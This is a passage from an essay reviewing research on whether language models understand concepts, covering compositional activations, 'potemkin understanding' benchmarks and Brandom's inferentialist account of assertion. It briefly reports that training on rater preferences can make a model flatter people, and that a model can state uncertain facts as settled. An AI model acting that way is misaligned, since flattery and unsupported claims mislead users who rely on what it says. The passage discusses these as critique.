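Here W and **b** turn the final grid into a list of the length the network uses. In this example, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), and we leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. The columns of the grid are (1, 2) and (3, 1) for "cats chase dogs", and (3, 1) and (1, 2) for "dogs chase cats". The two sentences have different codes made from the same parts. In a real network, W stretches and rotates the grid, so nobody could recognise the columns by eye.

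To test whether a network works this way, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles and fit the formula to the network's activations. They then replace the activations with the formula's output and check whether the network still answers correctly. They applied this test most fully to GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. With suitable roles, they replaced the model's activations for the input at every layer, and its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

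This formula is fairly rigid, whereas a flexible enough one could have produced the result by itself, as the non-linear maps did on untrained networks. For example, if the roles are left-to-right positions, the code for the letters QMZ, minus the code for QS, plus the code for VS, has to equal the code for VMZ. The choice of roles mattered more than their number. In small networks that copied or reordered letters, a scheme with 729 roles did worse than one with 21.

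The researchers also used the formula to edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as a description of the object and added the code for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then continued as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

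### Familiar combinations and new ones

A network could pass all these tests with one code for "cats as subject" and an unrelated code for "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected to a proposal of this kind because it leaves systematicity unexplained, since nothing connects the two codes. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left out certain pairs of word and role when they fitted the formula. For example, the data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the model's codes for the two were unrelated, the formula could only place the missing words by chance. It would place *n* words correctly once in *n*! attempts, or one in six for three words. It did much better than that in nearly all the networks, and in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This is good evidence for the second claim, that the models build different combinations from the same parts.

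However, the researchers withheld these pairs only from the formula, not from the models, whose training data presumably included "scientist" as a subject many times. The result therefore concerns how a model stores combinations it was trained on, and doesn't show that the model would create the right code for a new combination.

McCoy and colleagues raise this problem themselves. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. To explain how a network could have structured codes and still fail, McCoy and colleagues point to word2vec, an older system that stores one list of numbers for each word. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is said to come out close to "queen". But training sets each word's list separately. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, training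 would not give it the right numbers, so the pattern, though real, covers only words that occurred in training.

This counts against the third claim. The networks' design doesn't guarantee systematicity, and training seems to produce it unevenly. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbolic systems without fully becoming them, and they offer this as an alternative to both sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the formula's version of them, as if the formula had removed noise from a pattern that was already there. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a noisy implementation of a symbolic system is still an implementation.

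How much a guarantee matters depends on the question. Fodor and Pylyshyn needed one because they wanted to explain why every human mind is systematic, and showing that some networks turn out that way doesn't explain this. A guarantee seems less relevant to whether one particular model understands a concept. If the model reliably uses the same internal part for "cats" wherever cats come up, it doesn't seem to matter that different training could have produced a model that didn't. We usually accept that a person understands something even though bad teaching could have left them confused.

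Perfect regularity is also not always desirable. A short conventional program could do the tasks in McCoy and colleagues' study without error. But ordinary language is full of exceptions, and someone who worked out "kicked the bucket" from the meanings of its words would get it wrong.

### Recombination in large language models

Large language models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely be sure a combination is new to them. Experiments with controlled training data make this easier to check, but they use smaller models. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers use known words in familiar sentence structures almost perfectly, but in a 2022 study they failed almost completely at building structures deeper than those in their training data. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test, and the models improved significantly once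 researchers removed those features.

Invented languages also avoid the problem, since their words have no established meanings. When Lake and Baroni gave their task to GPT-4, it got 58% right. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite this figure as evidence that broad training on text doesn't produce systematicity, but a result from a 2023 model is little evidence about the models of 2026. They also conclude that current networks without built-in symbolic constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, but they base this mainly on experiments with one network of 1.4 million weights.

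McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of structure in how seven much larger language models, the largest with 27 billion weights, encode lists and sentences. GPT-OSS also did well on the six tasks, with over 96% accuracy on four, 94% on turning active sentences into passive ones and 76% on syllogisms. All seven models have public weights, which the method requires. Researchers without access to the leading closed models' weights can test only the first of the three claims on those models.

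## Defining a concept and applying it

Researchers can test a closed model only by asking it questions, and many of these come from exams written for people. A good score on a school or medical exam is strong evidence that a person understands the subject, even though the exam covers only a tiny part of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when the same inference is sound for a language model. The title refers to Grigory Potemkin, a Russian minister who, according to legend, put up fake village fronts to impress Catherine the Great.

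### Why a short exam works for people

A haiku is a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. No teacher could check how a pupil would judge every possible poem, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make that mistake when defining, writing and judging haikus, so a single question can expose it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that brief tests work because people have limited memory and need to share what they know, so they form compact mental models that they can also display concisely.

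Mancoridis and colleagues make the argument formal. Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

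if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

If people only ever interpret "haiku" in the first three ways in this table, a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept right.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about snow | 5-8-5 poem about snow | 5-7-5 poem about rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 |
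| Any poem of three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, except that no poem about rain counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because anyone who misunderstands haikus in a human way will accept it as a haiku. A model with the fourth interpretation would reject it and pass the test, but would be wrong about every haiku that mentions rain. This is potemkin understanding, where a model is right about everything in the keystone set but doesn't have the correct interpretation.

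If Fₗ is the set of interpretations that models might have, the exam is valid for models when Fₗ = Fₕ. This condition is stricter than necessary. The exam would also be valid if models could misinterpret the concept only in ways that people might, even if they avoided some human mistakes, or if it happened to catch the mistakes that only models make.

The distinction matters when judging how human the models' errors are. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested six models for 16 effects, mostly biases, found in a human sample, and each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one task, every model chose the option that maximises success, but only 30% of people did. A missing human bias like this one doesn't undermine an exam's validity, but mistakes that people never make do, and Mancoridis and colleagues set out to find some.

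### Thirty-two concepts and three ways of using them

Their main example concerns rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a poem whose first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", and asked for the last word of the third. It chose "soft". Asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the wrong pair of lines. In another example, it stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would work.

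To measure how common such failures are, the researchers tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. The models also had to use each concept in three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** decide whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- **Generation:** produce an instance that meets extra conditions, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
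- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Model | Classification, published rate | Classification, wrong answers | Generation, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
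| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice the share of wrong answers. Classification is a yes-or-no task, so a model that guesses will get half the answers wrong, and the researchers wanted guessing to count as total failure:

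potemkin rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

Overall, the models got 72.5% of the classifications right, and doubling the error rate of 0.275 gives 0.55. We can read this as the share of questions on which they guessed. A model that answered 45% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed at random on the other 55% would get half of its guesses wrong, or 27.5% of the total.

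### What the critics get right

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique of the study, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger and harder to interpret. A reader may well take 0.55 to mean that the models were wrong more than half the time. But the critique also halves the rates for generation and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. It arrives at 20% for each, when the models failed 40% of the time.

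Its other main objection, which is more serious, is that students often memorise a definition for an exam and can't apply it, so a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. The study has no human comparison group and relies instead on selected examples of mistakes that, in the researchers' judgement, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The examples are persuasive, but we can't tell from them how many of the other failures people would share.

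Some tasks were demanding. For Pareto optimality, where no player can do better without another doing worse, a model had to invent a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A person could understand the idea and still miscount. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, though each gave at most nine answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation tasks on psychological biases. Classifying biases was harder. The models had to say whether the author of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of these wrong, compared with 9% in game theory, where the definitions leave less room for judgement.

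The grading may also contain errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a database of the benchmark's questions and answers, includes a task about a couple who must each decide whether to dress up for a date. The models had to make the game symmetric, so that the payoffs don't depend on who is who. Gemini 2.0 proposed that each person gets 2 if both dress up, 5 if both dress down and −10 if they dress differently. That game is symmetric, but the database marks the answer incorrect. We can't estimate from a single case how often this happened.

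Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection about definitions, and tried larger keystone sets that also required up to four correct classifications. The share of cases in which a model then got ten further classifications right rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call the gain modest, but a model that is right 85% of the time on each question would get ten in a row right only about 20% of the time. The pass rate doubled with four extra questions, which suggests that a better exam does help.

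Definitions are also weak keystones because people can often apply a concept they can't define. Most of us recognise a weed or a friend, but any short definition of either will have exceptions. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models proposed definitions of everyday concepts and tried to find counterexamples. Even for the concepts that were easiest to attack, only about half of the counterexamples were valid (55% for "neighbour", 48% for "weed" and 47% for "friend"). To find a valid counterexample, a model has to apply both the definition and the concept and notice where the results differ. The concepts in the potemkin study mostly have textbook definitions, which a model could have seen many times in training.

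The study therefore doesn't establish that most of these failures are ones no person would make. It does show that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that the model would apply the concept correctly, regardless of how people would have scored. So anyone who wants to rely on a model's use of a concept has to test that use directly.

### When a model rejects its own examples

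A model that misapplies a concept might interpret it consistently but wrongly, like the pupil with the eight-syllable line, or it might treat the concept differently on different occasions. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, including the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether that text was an instance. Incoherence is the share of cases in which the two answers conflict, again doubled so that guessing scores 1.

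The pupil would score 0, because he would accept the faulty haikus he wrote. The models scored 0.22 overall, which means they contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, and o3-mini the lowest, 0.03. An earlier study similarly found that GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text or images that AI had generated, according to Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*.

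Incoherence is also a problem for the formal argument, because the definition of potemkin understanding requires a model to have one interpretation f that differs from f*. If a model treats a string as valid when writing it and as invalid when judging it, no single function describes its behavior.

Part of the incoherence may come from a bias toward classifying texts as instances. A model that classified everything as an instance would contradict itself on all of its non-instances, which make up half of the total, and so would score 1. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 and GPT-4o scored 0.88. In one case in the Stanford AIMS Lab database, GPT-4o generated a non-example of iterated dominance, which simplifies a game by repeatedly removing strategies that are always worse than another. It correctly explained why neither player had such a strategy, then classified the same text as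 an instance. The text begins with a definition of iterated dominance, so the model may have classified it by topic.

Self-contradiction doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 for incoherence but got 24% of the classifications and 52% of the edits wrong. It may have had consistent misconceptions, or its own examples may have been easier to judge than the researchers'.

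The researchers also used self-judgement in a more general procedure. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade its answers. It also had to grade versions of those answers to which it had added a subtle mistake. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

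Overall, the models' grades were wrong 31% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that rejects its own answer must be wrong about either the answer or the grade, and the procedure misses cases where both are wrong in the same way. But the bound assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. Missing a subtle mistake may instead be careless proofreading, which could explain why o3-mini scored 0.66 here but rarely contradicted itself on the simpler test. The keystone is also weak evidence of understanding, since one correct multiple-choice answer could be a guess.

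### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from late 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether the gap between defining a concept and applying it has narrowed. In the original study, reasoning gave no general advantage. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at classification, about the same at generation and clearly worse at editing.

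A newer paper, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested self-agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks. It scores perfect agreement as 1 and chance as 0, so subtracting a score from 1 gives incoherence on the 2025 scale. The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. Their incoherence was 0.11 and 0.33, an average of 0.22, the same as in 2025.

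The concepts, the prompts and most of the models were different, so this doesn't necessarily mean there was no progress. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, was almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests of examples and properties, so the scores must depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. The models also varied widely. GPT-5 scored 0.96 on valid examples and 0.91 on invalid ones, while Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44, the latter much worse than guessing. The lower average for invalid examples again fits a tendency to say yes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from inconsistency.

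Self-consistency is also a poor measure of whether a model applies a concept correctly. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models' self-consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. Ten models are too few to conclude that consistency makes a model worse, but it didn't make these models reliable.

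Other studies find a gap between knowing a rule and using it in harder tasks. *CORE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could state the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations, but did not use it to guide its solution to a problem. *CORE* proposes training that makes models base their reasoning on such concepts. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tests models on scenarios governed by many interacting rules. Some models left out a rule they needed, some applied an exception backwards, and some applied each rule correctly but lost an intermediate conclusion. People make all of these mistakes too, especially when tracking two hundred rules, so the mistakes are weaker evidence of an alien interpretation than the failed rhyme.

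### Missing, unused or outvoted

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap to how models store what they learn. Asking a model to explain multiplication and asking it to multiply 56 by 76 produce activations in different regions of its activation space, and nothing ensures that the explanation guides the calculation. The paper treats this as a limit of the architecture. But the separation doesn't always lead to wrong answers. Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 correctly, even though its explanation didn't match the method it used.

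Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the failed rhyme doesn't show that GPT-4o's understanding was an illusion. The model explained the scheme and recognised that the words didn't rhyme. In people, the abilities to explain, apply and check usually go together, so a failure in one is evidence against the others. A language model may use separate mechanisms for each. When it fails to apply a concept, the right mechanism could be missing, inactive, using an inaccurate representation of the case, or outweighed by less reliable mechanisms. The model may also have had too little computation available before answering. Any of these could explain the wrong word at the end of the line.

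There is evidence that a model can fail at a task despite having a sound mechanism for it. Rai and colleagues (2025) studied language models that made mistakes when balancing brackets, and raised their accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying reliable mechanisms the models already had. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague recovered an accurate street map from a neural network trained on Manhattan taxi journeys. The network still sometimes lost track of the taxi on difficult journeys because its internal signal for the taxi's position was too weak.

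Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, or how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does. GPT-4o might have had a deep understanding of rhyme with a weak hold on its poems, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because the model's weights are closed. The distinction is useful to developers because a missing mechanism requires more basic training, while a weak hold may only require getting the model to make better use of what it has learned.

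On an ability-based account, a weak hold on a concept is a failure to understand it, at least for the task in question. Queloz and Beckmann partly agree, because they attribute understanding only for a particular ability and range of cases. On their view, a model could understand ABAB rhyme for explaining it but not for writing it. This sounds odd when we say it of a person, because we expect someone who can explain the scheme, and can hear that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, to choose another word.

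## Making claims and answering for them: the inferentialist standard

When people explain a rhyme scheme and then break it, we criticize them for not following their own explanation. The American philosopher Robert Brandom builds a theory of concepts on this practice of holding speakers to what they say. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he imagines a parrot trained so that red things reliably cause it to squawk "That's red". If neuroscientists found the brain state behind the squawk, they could presumably read the colour from it and produce a squawk by stimulating it. The state would then pass the same tests that researchers use when they read and change a concept in a neural network. Brandom denies that the parrot has the concept of red, because it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured or that a red thing can't be green all over.

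People can be in the parrot's position too. Suppose you have a wand that lights up when pointed at anything "grivey", which includes cats and doorknobs but not dogs or window shades. You could sort everything in your house correctly and still not know what you had learned about any of it. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are equally uninformative until the owner explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means decide later. After that, a sticker describes its box, because what to do with the box follows from the sticker's colour.

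Brandom takes this idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote in 1958 that words describe objects only because they place those objects "in a space of implications". Sellars also described a space of reasons, where people justify what they say and ask others to do the same. Learning new labels or combining old ones isn't enough to enter this space. So a network that recombined its labels perfectly would still only be labelling things unless the combinations implied something further.

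A concept's meaning depends both on what justifies applying it and on what follows from applying it. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". The same evidence can justify both, but only the first implies that lightning won't kill the speaker tomorrow, so the sentences mean different things.

### Keeping score

In Brandom's theory, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment. Someone who says a figure is rectangular is committed to its being polygonal, whether or not they have thought about it. A speaker also needs entitlement, a right to the claim that comes from having good enough reasons. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) quotes Brandom's example of a red sky in the morning, which entitles a sailor to say a storm is probable unless something else, such as a rising barometer, counts against it. Two claims are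 incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

The inferences in these examples are material, which means they depend on the meanings of words like "rectangular" and "storm", not just on logical words like "and" or "if". Under the strict test in Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), an inference is good if it would be incoherent to accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. The inference about the rectangle passes this test, but a red sky is only a reason to expect a storm, and other facts can outweigh it.

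The claim "This raspberry is ripe" has connections of all these kinds.

| Connection | Examples |
|---|---|
| What entitles a speaker to it | The raspberry looks red. It came off the stalk easily. |
| What it commits the speaker to | The raspberry is a fruit. It is ready to eat. |
| What it excludes | The raspberry needs another week on the plant. |
| What removes an entitlement without excluding the claim | The lamp makes everything look red. |

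Brandom calls the practice of tracking these connections scorekeeping. Suppose Ann says that the raspberry is ripe because it looks red. Ben now counts her as committed to the claim and its consequences, and as entitled to them. If he repeats the claim to Carla on Ann's word, his entitlement depends on hers. When Carla points out the lamp, Ann and Ben each have to withdraw the claim or defend it in another way. The raspberry may still be ripe, and Ann can keep her claim if she also noticed that it came off the stalk easily. To understand what Ann said is to know what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

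Commitments differ from the functional roles that philosophers might attribute to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those roles are causal patterns, whereas a commitment concerns what a speaker ought to accept, even if nothing ever causes them to accept it.

### A speaker that has never seen red

The parrot responds to red things but draws no conclusions about them. A language model trained only on text can produce endless conclusions about red things but has never responded to one. How much this matters depends on which version of inferentialism we accept:

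- **Weak inferentialism:** inferential connections are necessary for having a concept. The parrot is an argument for this version.
- **Strong inferentialism:** they are also sufficient, provided they include connections to perception and action, such as calling something red on seeing it, or stopping at a red light.
- **Hyper-inferentialism:** inferences from claims to other claims are sufficient by themselves.

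Brandom holds the strong version of inferentialism. Hyper-inferentialism is plausible for "and" or "polygon" but hard to believe for "red", because someone could know everything that follows from something being red and still be unable to pick out a red thing.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that language models fit Brandom's theory. They acknowledge that a text-only model may fit just the hyper-inferentialist version, while a model that also processes images could fit the strong version, but they don't consider the difference a problem for their analysis. It surely is a problem for concepts like "red", since Brandom doesn't hold the hyper-inferentialist version.

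Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus thought experiment, are the best-known defenders of the objection that language models lack this kind of grounding. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, quotes their definition of meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and "communicative intent", or what the speaker is trying to convey. Training text contains the forms but not the intentions, so on this definition a system that learns only from text is missing half of the relation.

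A common reply, which also came up for the bridge feature, is that models inherit reference from human speakers. Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because they defer to people who can. Brandom's theory allows for this because it explains reference through anaphora, in which a word like "it" takes its reference from an earlier phrase. One speaker's "elm" can take its reference from another's in the same way.

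*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models lack the necessary intentions and that deference cannot replace them. A person who defers to botanists about elms presumably intends to talk about whatever botanists call elms, so deference itself involves an intention. The paper accepts that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models produce. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023) object more narrowly that patterns in text capture only part of meaning, because writing is only one part of how people use language.

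Søgaard (2025) counts sixteen possible positions on whether language models and chatbots have inferential or referential meaning, and on what produces it. Only five had defenders, and he argues for a sixth, that language models and chatbots have both kinds of meaning, produced by causes inside and outside the systems. According to Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Søgaard had earlier suggested that the "pointing game", explaining a word by pointing at something, remained a crucial part of understanding language.

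Inherited reference may be enough for a model's word "elm" to refer to elms. It doesn't satisfy strong inferentialism, which also requires the right response to an elm in view, but by that standard many people also have only a partial concept of an elm. Even if this were settled, a model could refer to the right thing and still say something false about it, as Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*. The paper therefore turns from reference to commitment and accountability.

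### Testing commitments and entitlements

Knowing what follows from a claim is an ability that researchers can test by asking questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines an epistemic obligation as a further claim that a speaker can't coherently deny after asserting something. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France can't then coherently name Portugal as the country whose capital is Paris. The context has to stay the same, because a sarcastic answer, or one about a different kind of geometry, doesn't carry the same obligations.

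Models sometimes fail such tests even in short arguments. Anyone who accepts that whatever is obligatory is permitted should also accept that whatever isn't permitted isn't obligatory. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often judge linked inferences like these inconsistently.

Entitlement needs a separate test because a claim can be true and consistent with everything else a model says but still have no support. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. A user who trusts the claim may repeat it to other people, who then rely on an entitlement the model never had. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes measuring how far the strength of a model's wording exceeds the support for what it says. If a model presents an uncertain result as settled, readers will use that result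 as a premise in their own reasoning, and the model will never have to answer for what they conclude.

### Withdrawing a reason without withdrawing the claim

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a view on which anyone who asserts something commits to withdrawing it if someone shows that it is false. Scorekeeping also requires a speaker who loses one reason to work out which claims depended on it and which have other support, as Ann did with the raspberry.

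Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this in ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion weights. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B had priority. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. The right answer was still B, because B had the highest score. In other cases, another candidate had the highest score, so the answer had to change.

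They also used three existing tests, one of tracking a changing situation (bAbI) and two of logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives the average share of correct answers, with and without a brief written explanation before the second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with explanation | Should change, with explanation |
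|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The 93.1% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ruled out whoever had lost priority and chose the best of the rest would get every changed answer right and every unchanged answer wrong. In some of its written explanations, the model did this, comparing only the other two candidates as if losing priority had made the first one ineligible.

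The wording may have encouraged this mistake, since withdrawing a statement and repeating the question can suggest that a different answer is expected. Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge independently and not assume that the answer should change. This raised accuracy on questions whose answer hadn't changed from 54.9% to 64.3% in the candidate task, but lowered it slightly in FOLIO, so a misleading hint can't explain the whole problem. Fine-tuning on examples of a task helped much more, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other tasks, which suggests that the models had mostly learned how withdrawal works in that task. The strongest models of 2026, none of which are among the ten, may do better.

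Conventional software can do this kind of revision reliably. Park and colleagues cite work from 1979 on truth maintenance systems, which record the justification for each belief and update the beliefs when an assumption changes. Such a program could pass the raspberry test if someone typed in the claims and the links between them, but few people would say it understood what a raspberry is. Revising claims correctly therefore seems necessary for meeting Brandom's standard but isn't sufficient.

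Models also seldom retract their own wrong answers without being told to, although they can, according to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025). In Park and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, they often gave up correct answers. Both results would make sense if models respond more to what a conversation seems to call for than to the reasons behind a claim, but neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

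In a much smaller test, reported in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then stipulated a research finding that contradicted one of the premises in its answer. The model remained coherent and discussed revising its position, but never clearly withdrew the premise. This is one answer from one model, but it illustrates how a model can discuss revising a claim without clearly doing so.

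### Rain that the speaker doesn't believe in

Some consequences of a claim come from the act of making it. If John says that the traffic light is red, we can infer from what he says that traffic should stop. We can also infer, from the fact that he says it, that he can see the light and believes it is red. The philosopher G. E. Moore made famous an example of a sentence that nobody can sensibly assert: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it, which the second half denies.

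*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 200 sentences of this form. Except for Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering, the models found them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't make the models more likely to accept them.

The researchers then put the same words in a different situation. A pupil called Robin has to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. She says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is no longer odd, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. Models that reasoned before answering accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading them than when she was asserting them. For ordinary sentences, the difference was only 6 points. The models were therefore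 responding to what Robin was doing as well as to her words.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs that the models were reasoning about the speaker. They asked which sentences Robin could say in various states of mind, including one where her evidence shows that something is true but she believes it is false. The models answered that in this state she could say only that it was false. Yet when asked what state Robin might be in if she said a Moorean sentence, the models included this same state, contradicting their earlier answer. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know which sentences are paradoxical but haven't grasped what asserting something demands of the person who does it.

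Mentioning Moore is weak evidence for this, since a philosophy student would do it too. The mismatch is stronger evidence, but the models may have been right about who could say the sentence. Zheng and colleagues describe a woman on a glass walkway. Inspection results and many safe crossings give her grounds for saying it is safe, but she still steps back from the glass, so she can also truthfully say she doesn't believe it. If the models were right about who could say the sentence, their mistake was in what they allowed the speaker to say. Either way, their two sets of answers don't seem to come from a single grasp of what assertion requires.

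### Who keeps the score?

Even a model that passed all these tests might not be making claims, because commitment is a status as well as an ability. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models have something like this status. They point out that models learn material inferences directly from how people use language. A model can infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple" without a programmer supplying the general rule. It can also infer "I can buy a paperback priced at twenty dollars" from "I have twenty dollars", which people accept even though the inference would fail if there were no bookshop nearby.

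Arai and Tsugawa also compare training on human feedback with the social practice of correcting speakers. People choose between a model's answers, and training makes answers like the rejected ones less likely. Arai and Tsugawa treat this as a sanction. Models can now rate each other's answers too. On their account, shared practices of this kind determine which answers are correct.

But Brandom distinguishes what people do from what they ought to do, and ratings record only what raters prefer. If raters enjoy flattery, training on their ratings will make a model flatter them, but that doesn't make the flattery true. Arai and Tsugawa recognise that people could distort a model's answers, for instance by replacing "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout its training text. They also leave open whether models are rational agents in Brandom's sense.

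Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when people converse with a model, only the people keep score. The model produces sentences that can serve as moves in the game, but people decide whether those sentences are correct and answer for them, and the sentences have no standing until someone uses them. For example, if a shop's chatbot promises a refund, customers will expect the shop to pay.

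*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* reaches a similar conclusion from the way models learn, according to Sambrotta's commentary on it (2026). The article relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. Adults who correct a child's claim treat the child as answerable for it, and the child learns to treat the rule as a standard. The article argues that training only adjusts a model until its output fits the statistical pattern.

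The article also considers whether models make claims on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. It rejects this because usually no identifiable person or organisation stands behind the model's output, though the shop with the chatbot looks like an exception. It also rejects a comparison with young children, who make claims in a partial way, arguing that models lack even a partial sensitivity to rules of inference. It concludes that models simulate assertion, and that users treat the results as claims in a kind of make-believe. Sambrotta proposes calling them "degenerate speech acts".

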